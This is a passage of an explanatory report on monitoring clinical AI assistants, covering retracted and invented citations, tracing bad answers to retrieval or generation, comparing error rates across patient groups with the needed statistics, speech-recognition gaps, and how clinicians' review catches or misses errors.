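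AI tools with access to search don't always check whether a paper has been retracted. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including requests for an overview of the paper's topic. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 papers. Depending on the tool, the overviews included the retracted paper without a warning for 2 to 8 of the 15. Three tools designed for research did not answer all five questions correctly for any paper. The test was small and the tools have changed since, but being marketed for research clearly did not guarantee that a tool checked for retractions.

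A lookup in a catalogue of papers works much better. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* also found that OpenAlex, a large open catalogue, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers. A deployer can look up every cited paper this way and report the share of citations that point to retracted papers. The lookup should also cover papers that users upload, a gap in academic search tools that Tay examined in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*.

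Links are even easier to check automatically. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited in answers to research questions. Between 5% and 18% didn't open. The researchers looked for each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a link as dead if the archive had a copy of the page, and as probably invented if it didn't. By this test, the systems invented 3% to 13% of all their links, though the archive is incomplete and some of these pages may have existed.

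Distinguishing invented links from dead pages is useful because they need different fixes. About a third of the broken links from OpenAI's research agent seemed to be invented, and the rest were dead pages that a fresher index might have removed. All of GPT-4.1's broken links seemed to be invented, so a fresher index would have done little to reduce them.

In a further experiment, three models could check their own links while writing, and the share of broken links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links in the three models' final answers, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. The hospital should report these links separately, since counting them all as failures would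 greatly overstate how many links are broken.

In a hospital, a citation is usually an identifier for a note or test result. Software can check that the identifier exists, that it belongs to the right patient, and that the retrieval system gave the model that document. An identifier that passes only the first check could link to another patient's blood test. A source can pass all three checks without supporting the claim, so auditors still have to judge whether it does.

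### Sourcing faults in news answers

News organisations have studied faulty sources on a larger scale. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems in 45% of answers, sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

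The sourcing faults listed in the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study include invented links, credit to the wrong outlet for a syndicated story, and false claims about whether a source is available. It would be useful for the hospital to add false claims about availability to its own categories. If its assistant writes that a patient's record contains no scan when the search has failed, the clinician may order another scan.

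The EBU was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants behind those results have since changed considerably, so the results are a poor guide to current error rates. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found chatbots presenting content from these outlets in September 2026. Such a source may be current and its link may work, so none of the measures above would catch it. A newsroom would need its own list of publishers that the tool must not rely on.

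### Assigning a bad answer to its cause

Once auditors have found a bad answer, they can trace its cause in four steps:

1. The auditor uses the full record to write the correct answer and list the documents that establish it. If no such document existed at the time, or if the document itself was wrong, the fault lies in the source.
2. The auditor checks whether the trace shows those documents among the text that the model received. If it doesn't, the fault lies in retrieval, and the auditor works back through the stages to find where the tool lost them.
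3. If the model did receive the documents and they were enough to give the correct answer, the fault lies in generation, the step in which the model writes.
4. If the trace doesn't settle the matter, the auditor records the cause as undetermined.

The hospital cannot carry out the second step if it stores only questions and answers. *Introduction to evaluation & monitoring RAG applications*, a guide from the software supplier Databricks, recommends logging retrieval and other intermediate steps for this reason.

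Software could take over part of the third step. Joren and colleagues define context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. On 115 test cases, a language model judged sufficiency with 93% accuracy. But the definition doesn't require the information to be correct. The March letter gives a plausible apixaban dose, so it counts as sufficient. If the hospital used this test alone, it would blame the model for a mistake that retrieval caused. The auditors have to ask whether the text was enough for the correct answer, which they can do only after reading the full record.

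For the apixaban answer, the record was not at fault, because the April note gave the dose as 2.5 mg. The trace shows that the model received the March letter but not the April note, so retrieval failed. The auditor then looks for the stage of retrieval that failed. The note had been in the index for a month, and the clinician had permission to read it. When the auditor repeats the search, the note ranks fourteenth because it is mostly about kidney function and mentions apixaban in one line. The assistant passes only the top ten results to the model, so the fault lies in ranking.

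The auditor can confirm this by adding the April note to the stored input and rerunning the model several times. If it gives 2.5 mg in nine runs out of ten, ranking was the main cause, but the model also has a small problem with conflicting documents, and the hospital should record both. If the hospital raises the limit from ten results to twenty, it should rerun all its planted questions, because the extra text could make other answers worse.

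By contrast, in April 2026 clinicians noticed wrongly added doses in Scout's discharge summaries. This was a generation fault, as the notes were sound, so better retrieval would not have helped.

Duke changed the task so that the model had to copy medication information word for word and could not calculate doses. It made this change first in the task under evaluation, then in the saved version that clinicians reuse, and finally in Scout's standing instructions, which apply to all users. The correction was in place by June. Copying word for word also makes later checks easier, because software can compare the text of the answer with the note.

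The hospital can count the causes of bad answers in its monthly audit, but 13 bad answers are too few for firm conclusions. If six of them were retrieval faults, the true share could plausibly be from 23% to 71%. Pooling three months would give about 39 bad answers, and if 18 were retrieval faults, the range would narrow to between 32% and 61%. The automated checker finds about 416 bad answers a month, but these could misrepresent the causes. A checker that searches the same index as the assistant will miss many retrieval faults, so the hospital would underestimate them and spend too much effort on the model.

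## Comparing performance across groups of people

The hospital's 2.6% error rate is an average over all patients whose records the assistant searches. Some patients may get far more bad answers than others, for example because they have very long histories or needed an interpreter when staff took their notes. To find out, the hospital has to choose subgroups in advance and measure performance separately for each.

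### Whose group matters and what can differ

A subgroup can consist of the people an answer is about or the people who use the tool. If a doctor asks an assistant for a patient's apixaban dose and gets the wrong one, the patient bears the harm, so the hospital should compare performance across patients by characteristics such as age, sex, race and language. But the doctor writes the question, and a doctor who writes in a second language may get worse answers about every patient. In a consumer health chatbot, the user and the subject are usually the same person. With an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note, the patient and the clinician both supply the input, so patient groups and clinician groups matter.

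Groups can differ in more than the rate of unsupported claims:

| What can differ | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | More wrong doses for patients with long records | Share of answers with a serious unsupported claim |
| Omissions | More missed allergies when an interpreter was present | Share of required facts missing |
| Refusals | More declined questions about psychiatric patients | Share of in-scope requests declined |
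| Advice | Weaker pain relief for the same injury | Change in advice when only the stated group changes |
| Tone | "Refuses treatment" for one patient, "worried about side effects" for another | Auditors' ratings, with the patient's group hidden |
| Speech recognition | More misheard words from patients with some accents | Share of words transcribed wrongly |

An AI system's output can differ in tone between groups even when every claim is supported. *Beyond Time Saved*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI scribes, cites studies in which clinicians' own notes were more likely to describe patients from minority backgrounds in stigmatising terms. An assistant that summarises such notes accurately may repeat those terms.

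The hospital should choose groups for which it has a reason to expect a difference, and these need not be demographic. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of emergency triage in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in patients' priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Broad groups can also hide problems. If the assistant works well for Spanish speakers but badly for Vietnamese speakers, a single category for everyone who prefers a language other than English will obscure that difference.

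### How an average hides a failure

Suppose patients who need an interpreter account for 5% of the hospital's answers, or 1,000 of the 20,000 each month. If the error rate for those answers doubles from 2.6% to 5.2%, these patients get 52 bad answers a month instead of 26. The overall rate rises only from 2.6% to 2.7%, and the auditors would expect to find just under 14 bad answers in their 500 audits instead of 13. Even if the group's error rate reached 20%, they would expect to find about 17, which could easily happen by chance if the tool hadn't changed.

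*Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar effect with medical groups. The researchers wrote 100 fictional cases of chronic kidney disease and asked four models to spot missing drugs that protect the kidneys. In 75 cases, the patient lacked one or two such drugs, for a total of 105 omissions, and in the other 25 no drug was missing. Each model reviewed every case three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. In 20 cases, the patient's kidneys had almost stopped working and the missing drug was a renin-angiotensin inhibitor, a common treatment for high blood pressure.

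| Model | Omissions found in the 20 advanced cases | Other omissions found | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 17 of 20 (85%) | 85 of 85 (100%) | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 85 of 85 (100%) | 91.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 20 (10%) | 84 of 85 (98.8%) | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 82 of 85 (96.5%) | 80.0% |

The advanced cases made up 19% of the omissions, so they lowered the overall scores noticeably. If they had made up 2%, as they might in a general clinic, Gemini's overall score would have been about 97%.

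A low score on the advanced cases doesn't necessarily mean that a model was unsafe. The international guideline behind the test doesn't recommend starting this drug in patients with such poor kidney function, so the researchers had to write their own rule. The models gave a reason every time they left the drug out, and GPT-5.4 left it out only for the nine patients on dialysis, which many doctors would consider reasonable. But a hospital would still want to know that the advice these patients get depends so heavily on the choice of model. Although the test was carefully stratified, the 20 cases were too few to compare men with women.

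### How many answers a comparison needs

To compare error rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups of equal size, the hospital needs roughly this many graded answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the groups do not differ. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For rates of 2.6% and 5.2%, n is 7.84 × 0.0746 / 0.000676, or about 865.

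Only about 25 of the 500 random audits each month involve patients who need an interpreter, so reaching 865 would take about 35 months. Over that time the hospital would audit 19 times as many answers about other patients. Including all of those in the comparison would reduce the wait to about two years, which is still far too long to leave patients with twice the usual error rate. A single month of audits is weak evidence, because even at an error rate of 5.2%, there is a 26% chance that 25 audits contain no bad answers.

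Large differences are easier to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 2.6% from one of 10.4% takes about 150 answers per group, which the random audit would collect in six months. The hospital should decide which differences it would act on and report how long its audit would take to detect them. Otherwise, readers may take "no significant difference" to mean that the groups get equally good answers.

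### Oversampling and partial pooling

If the auditors grade 250 answers a month from the smaller group, they reach 865 in under four months. Because this stratified sample overrepresents the smaller group, the hospital has to weight the results when it calculates its overall error rate. If the total stays at 500 audits, only 250 remain for everyone else, and the standard error of the overall rate rises from 0.71 to about 0.96 percentage points. Keeping the original audit and adding 225 answers from the smaller group avoids that increase, but the extra answers would take about 38 hours a month at ten minutes each. For a group that accounts for 1% of answers, the auditors would need more than four months to reach 865 even if they read all 200 of its answers every month.

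The automated checker can read every answer, but its flag rates alone do not give a fair comparison between groups. Suppose both groups have a true error rate of 2.6% and the checker catches 80% of bad answers in each. If its specificity is 0.97 in one group and 0.95 in the other, it will flag about 5% of answers in the first and 7% in the second. A checker might well make more mistakes on notes written through an interpreter. The hospital would need enough graded answers from each group to correct for this, so the original problem remains.

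Partial pooling makes better use of small samples by combining a group's own error rate with the overall rate:

pooled estimate = w × group rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own rate, and τ is the typical spread of true error rates between groups. The weight w increases with the group's sample size. Suppose the auditors find two bad answers among 25 for patients who need an interpreter. The raw rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 25%. If τ is one percentage point, and the hospital uses the overall rate of 2.6% to calculate s, then w is 0.09 and the pooled estimate is 3.1%. With 20 bad answers among 250, the raw rate is still 8%, but w is 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 5.3%.

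Pooling prevents two chance errors from making a group look much worse than it is. But it also pulls the estimate for a group with a real problem towards the average, and with only a few groups the hospital has little information from which to estimate τ. The hospital should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates and collect more answers from any group whose raw rate looks bad.

### Limiting false alarms across many groups

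A hospital might compare each of 12 groups with everyone else and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test. If the tests are independent and no group really differs, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. If it repeats the tests every month, it should expect about seven false alarms a year.

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave three models 286 radiology cases, changed the patient's stated race and sex, and collected 123,552 diagnoses. Of 216 comparisons between racial groups, ten had a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups do not differ, so chance alone would produce about 11 such results. The smallest p-value was 0.02, which would not remain significant after any standard correction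 for 216 comparisons.

Horiuchi and colleagues concluded that the models had racial and sex biases. They did not correct for the number of comparisons because they were exploring possible biases and didn't want to miss real ones. That is a reasonable way to decide what to test next, but the race results are no stronger than expected from unbiased models. Those results also don't prove that the models are unbiased, because the study could have missed small differences.

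Corrections differ in how strict they are. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with that limit, then relaxes the limit at each step until a result fails. Both keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. With five groups, the limits work out as follows:

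| Group | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni flags only group A, Holm flags A and B, and Benjamini-Hochberg flags A to D. The hospital can use Benjamini-Hochberg, the most lenient method, if a flag only leads to more audits, but Holm is safer if the hospital would switch the tool off for a flagged group.

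Stricter limits require larger samples. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 groups, telling 2.6% from 5.2% takes about 1,520 answers per group instead of 865. This is a strong reason to choose a few groups in advance and treat any others as exploratory. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also recommends corrections designed for results that keep arriving over time. It covers programs that predict diagnoses or risks rather than language models, but the statistical problem is the same.

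### Paired tests

A paired test gives a model the same case several times and changes only the patient's stated group. A hospital could run one fictional record with the patient described as a Black woman and then as a White man. The illness is the same each time, so it can't explain a change in the answer. The hospital also doesn't need anyone's real demographic data.

Language models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a test of a clinical AI agent that changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs overall, and in 17.9% of runs testing caution with controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race alters 15% of decisions about such drugs, race may have had no effect, because repeating the same prompt could change as many. The hospital should measure how often decisions change between identical runs before it interprets any difference between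 groups.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on pain treatment. They used 50 cases a clinical expert wrote for an earlier project and six they drafted with an AI model. Each patient appeared in eight versions, covering four races and two sexes. In some runs the prompt stated race and sex, and in others a name suggested them. The researchers compared the other versions with the White male version of the same case.

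None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main stage was statistically significant after correction for all of them. A few differences were significant when the researchers corrected each model's results separately, and these favoured Black patients. For pain ratings, the results ruled out any gap of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise. In a first stage with four small models and six cases, the researchers could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings had a much larger effect than the patient's identity, with the share of responses giving the White male patient the higher opioid dose ranging from 6% to 93%.

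The number of cases limits such a test more than the number of runs does. With six cases, the smallest p-value their case-level test could produce was 2/64, or about 0.03, so no difference, however large, could have been significant after correction for seven comparisons. A paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 2.8 × s/√n, where n is the number of cases and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If s is 25 percentage points, a test with 50 cases can detect a difference of about 10 points, and one with 200 cases can detect about 5.

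Other research has often found bias. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 review in which 22 of 24 studies found it. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested emergency triage and found gaps between groups defined by both sex and race. The findings may differ partly because some studies tested older models. In pain treatment, tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found differences between groups, while a later test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases did not. Method probably matters too, since few earlier studies measured the noise floor. But Young and Matthews used one short prompt format and had the models choose from fixed options, so their null result may not apply to a tool that writes long summaries.

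Paired tests can't replace audits of real cases, because they hold constant many causes of unequal performance. A patient who speaks little English may have shorter notes, more transcription errors and a history taken through an interpreter. Changing "English-speaking" to "Vietnamese-speaking" in a complete, well-written record doesn't reproduce these differences.

A paired test also compares the assistant's answers with each other, not with the correct answer. If the assistant gives both versions of a patient the same wrong dose, the test shows no difference. Some differences between answers are correct, because the normal range for a blood test can depend on sex. The hospital can use paired tests to check a new model before release, but it still needs graded answers about real patients to learn which patients get wrong answers.

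### Speech and language

The evidence for unequal performance is more consistent in speech recognition, which affects AI scribes and any record assistant that later reads their notes. Researchers usually measure speech recognition performance with the word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognition systems on recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine, although for one system the gap with White speakers was small enough to be due to chance. Systems that use a language model to write the transcript did not have larger racial gaps than older ones. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found average error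 rates across four commercial products of 15% for White speakers and 20% to 23% for three other groups. IBM's product, however, had an error rate of 21% for both Black and White speakers.

In the test by Ginjala and colleagues, the system with the lowest error rate for Black speakers also had the largest relative gap, with error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. An older system had a much smaller relative gap but got 41.6% of words wrong for Black speakers. A hospital that chose between them only by the ratio between groups would pick the older system, which performed badly for everyone, so the hospital should also look at each group's error rate.

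Clinical recordings are harder to transcribe. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of home nursing visits in which one Amazon product had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) tested eight systems on 162 recordings of psychiatric interviews in India. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had error rates of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada.

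Kumar and colleagues compared error rates across groups of speakers for another system, Sarvam. Its median error rate was 57% for patients and 50% for clinicians, though the recordings included only seven clinicians. The error rate was higher for women than men in Hindi (56% against 47%), but higher for men in Kannada (60% against 50%). Across all three languages, the rates were 47% for women and 51% for men, so the combined figures do not show the higher error rate for women who speak Hindi.

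Word error rates weight every word equally. According to *Voice Agents* (2026), clinical speech that mixes languages can produce many errors in the words that matter most for the task even when overall recognition looks acceptable. On Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 added nearly 10 words that nobody said for every 100 spoken, mostly repeated phrases and filler, and it turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". The hospital should therefore count errors in drug names, doses and symptoms separately.

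Interpreters add another source of error. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged visits between English-speaking clinicians and Spanish-speaking patients, with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. One AI scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other repeated 12. The scribes repeated 8 and 10, respectively, of the 10 mistakes that misreported the patient's words, but 3 and 2 of the 10 that misreported the clinician's.

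In one staged visit, the interpreter left out a patient's remark that he didn't hear well, and one scribe wrote that he had "no other hearing problems". The scribes sometimes did better than the interpreter. For example, one recovered a mention of wheezing from the original Spanish. The visits were few and scripted, and the products have probably changed since the test in August 2025.

There is little evidence from real consultations on how performance differs between groups of patients. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch doctors and interviewed 48 patients. Discomfort with the scribe did not differ by age, ethnic background or education. This result concerns comfort rather than accuracy, and the researchers did not invite some patients because of a language barrier. The doctors reported that summaries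 tended to be worse when patients switched between languages. In Singapore, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* studied a tool that supports five languages, but the consultations it observed included no Tamil or Cantonese.

### Missing group data and privacy

All these comparisons depend on knowing who belongs to which group, and hospital records are often unclear about this. *Inclusion of Language Preference in Clinical One-Liners* examined 2,336 hospital admissions of patients who preferred a language other than English. The opening line of the admission note mentioned the patient's language preference in only 21.2% of them, so software that relied on that line to identify these patients would miss nearly four in five.

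A dedicated language field is better but imperfect. *Gaps in Documenting Interpreter Service Utilization Among Emergency Department Clinicians* began with 8,184 emergency visits by patients with a non-English preference, then excluded 1,241 because the patients also listed English and 224 because the record listed no language.

Wrong entries usually make a real difference between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the patients recorded as needing an interpreter do not need one, a true error rate of 5.2% among patients who do will appear as about 4.7%. The number of graded answers needed per group to detect the difference then rises from about 865 to 1,270. Patients with no entry may also differ from the rest, for example because they arrived unconscious, so the hospital should report them as a separate group rather than drop them.

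Some patients will object to the hospital using their race, language or disability to monitor software, and their objection is reasonable. They may have given this information only for their care, and a table linking it to clinical questions and errors is a new record that could leak. People in small groups are also easier to re-identify. But if the hospital collects none of this information, it can't discover that the assistant fails one group twice as often as others, and the patients in that group bear the consequences.

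The hospital can reduce the risk by using information already in the record and linking it only to audited answers. It should also avoid publishing results for very small groups. Where possible, it should hide the patient's group from auditors, which also keeps the label from influencing their grades. Guessing race from names would avoid having to ask patients, but it would add errors and create a sensitive label that patients never agreed to and had no chance to correct.

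The objection is stronger for consumer chatbots. Liu and Liu point out that the main US health privacy law doesn't cover many of them, and that companies may combine conversations with other personal data. Such companies should rely more on paired tests and on volunteers who agree to share their details.

Some useful comparisons need no new sensitive data. The hospital already knows how long each record is and whether staff booked an interpreter, and these facts may be closer to the cause of an error than race or nationality. If the assistant fails mainly on records with interpreted consultations, the hospital can start by checking how those notes are written.

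## Measuring how reviewers treat the output

The hospital's error rates so far describe what the assistant writes. Patient outcomes also depend on the clinicians who review the answers and correct some of the errors. Many organisations give this review as the main reason their tool is safe. But reviewers can become less careful even when the tool stays the same, so the hospital has to monitor the review too.

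### How many errors get past review

The number that matters for patients is:

errors reaching use = answers × error rate × (1 − share caught)

With 20,000 answers a month and an error rate of 2.6%, the assistant gives 520 bad answers a month. If reviewers catch 60% of these, they miss 208. If they catch only 40%, they miss 312, which is 50% more. The monthly audit would show no change, because it grades the assistant's answers and not what clinicians did with them.

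Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which every minute has the same chance of turning up an error that is still there:

share caught = 1 − e^(−t/a)

Here t is the time a reviewer spends checking and a is the average time it takes to find an error. If a is five minutes, reviewers need about 4.6 minutes per answer to catch 60% of errors, and 2.6 minutes to catch 40%. The shorter check would save the hospital's clinicians about 676 hours a month but let through 104 additional serious errors, or one for every 6.5 hours saved. Reviewers on busy wards could gradually shift to shorter checks without anyone deciding that they should.

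A better tool doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get through. In Lijo's model, a well-informed reviewer stops checking when another minute is no longer likely to be worth the time. A better tool makes a remaining error less likely, so the reviewer stops sooner and misses as many errors as before. If the supplier halved the assistant's error rate to 1.3%, clinicians could check less and catch only 20% of the 260 bad answers, so 208 would still get through. Real clinicians won't follow the model exactly, but the hospital shouldn't assume that halving the error rate would halve the harm.

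Reviewers may also trust a tool more than they should. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. For example, a doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing 5 mg of apixaban because the summary wrongly gives that dose, and an error of omission by prescribing penicillin because the summary doesn't mention the patient's allergy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medical and military research that found people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

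### What experiments have found

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning language models. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%.

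These scores average all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice the average loss, or 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

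An older experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 images with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. By contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists and other experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so this figure isn't a miss rate. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates seemed to be further from the truth.

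Evidence also comes from errors that nobody introduced deliberately. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. Outside medicine, Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants used a model on an ordinary-looking task that the model handled badly. They finished faster than colleagues without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

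There is also good evidence that human review can catch errors. *For the record*, a review of speech tools in dentistry and wider health care, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, auditors found one invented statement in 50 drafts, about a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed the statement, but the least experienced left it in.

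A tool can make doctors more accurate overall and still lead them to make new mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a retrieval tool's answer with cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

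Having a human in the loop therefore does not always make a tool safe. If the hospital's reviewers caught errors at the rate implied by the speech recognition figures, about 64 of the 520 bad answers would get through each month. If they did as badly as the inexperienced mammogram readers, about 417 would. The tasks are too different for either figure to be a forecast, but the range shows why the hospital can't just assume what share of errors its reviewers catch. Having every answer read properly may not be realistic either. According to Noori and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration has emphasised that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee all the outputs of generative AI.

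### Reading the everyday signals

The hospital's traces already contain a lot of information about review. The difficulty is that nearly every number has an innocent explanation and a worrying one. The figures here are hypothetical:

| Signal | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept 90% of summaries unchanged | The summaries are good | Clinicians approve them unread |
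| The average edit shrinks from 12% of the words to 4% | The summaries have improved | Clinicians have stopped correcting them |
| Most edits change only the layout | The facts were already right | Clinicians tidy the text and skip the facts |
| Time before approval falls from 60 seconds to 20 | Clinicians have learned where to look | They skim |
| Clinicians open a cited source for 5% of answers | They already know the patient | Nobody checks the evidence |
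| Clinicians override 70% of warnings | Most warnings are wrong or irrelevant | Clinicians dismiss them by habit |
| One doctor edits 80% of summaries and another 10% | They have different patients or tastes | The second doctor doesn't check |

Acceptance rates depend on which drafts the hospital counts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined 11 months of logs from 75 staff at a New York health system, where software drafted replies to patients' messages. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. But the software wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of the messages received no reply, so many unused drafts were probably not rejections. Changes to the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests that the quality of the drafts mattered too.

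The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, since correcting a dose may change only one digit. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details but also moved sections and condensed text. The hospital should therefore count changes to numbers, drug names and negations separately from other edits. Separate counts also show which facts the assistant tends to get wrong.

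Time before approval is most informative when it is very short. A clinician can't read a 400-word summary in ten seconds, so software can safely count a summary approved that quickly as unread. A long delay is harder to interpret, because the clinician may have been checking the record or may have left the summary open while talking to a patient.

A clinician may open a source without properly checking the claim. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to rate whether each cited source supported the tool's answer, which gave the doctors a reason to look at the evidence. When doctors had initially been right and the tool was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no source supported the tool, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers seemed to have support. Even so, when the answer is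 wrong, a citation that looks relevant may well do more harm than no citation.

Staff are sometimes right to ignore a warning. Doctors at the intensive care unit in Bern complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. Noori and colleagues found that 16.5% of the alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, and the unit stopped sending those. A monitoring programme that treated every ignored alarm as carelessness would have blamed the doctors for a problem with the timing of the alarms.

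Reviewers also differ widely in how often they correct the output. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, 41% reported correcting nearly all of their notes, while 16% reported correcting a tenth or fewer. The survey can't show which doctors corrected the right amount, because they may have had different tools and patients. The hospital can compare clinicians more fairly when they work in the same department and use the assistant for the same task.

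When clinicians start to accept more summaries unchanged, the audited error rate helps to explain why. If the rate falls, the summaries have probably improved. If it stays at 2.6%, clinicians may be checking less.

### Unresolved alerts at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has one of the best-documented measures of how clinicians respond to a language model. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's work, whereas clinicians check the output of the record assistant. AI Consult reads each entry in the patient's record and shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for advice, or red for a possible safety problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

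*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last rating was still red in at least one category. For clinicians without the tool, Penda ran the model in the background and hid the results, so it could measure how often visits ended in red when clinicians didn't see the alerts.

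Penda needed this comparison group to tell whether the alerts were working. In the first weeks, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were having little effect. Penda then made the software faster, sent colleagues to coach clinicians, and told each clinician their own rate and how it compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The clinicians with the highest rates improved at first but got worse again towards the end. Penda made the changes at about the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

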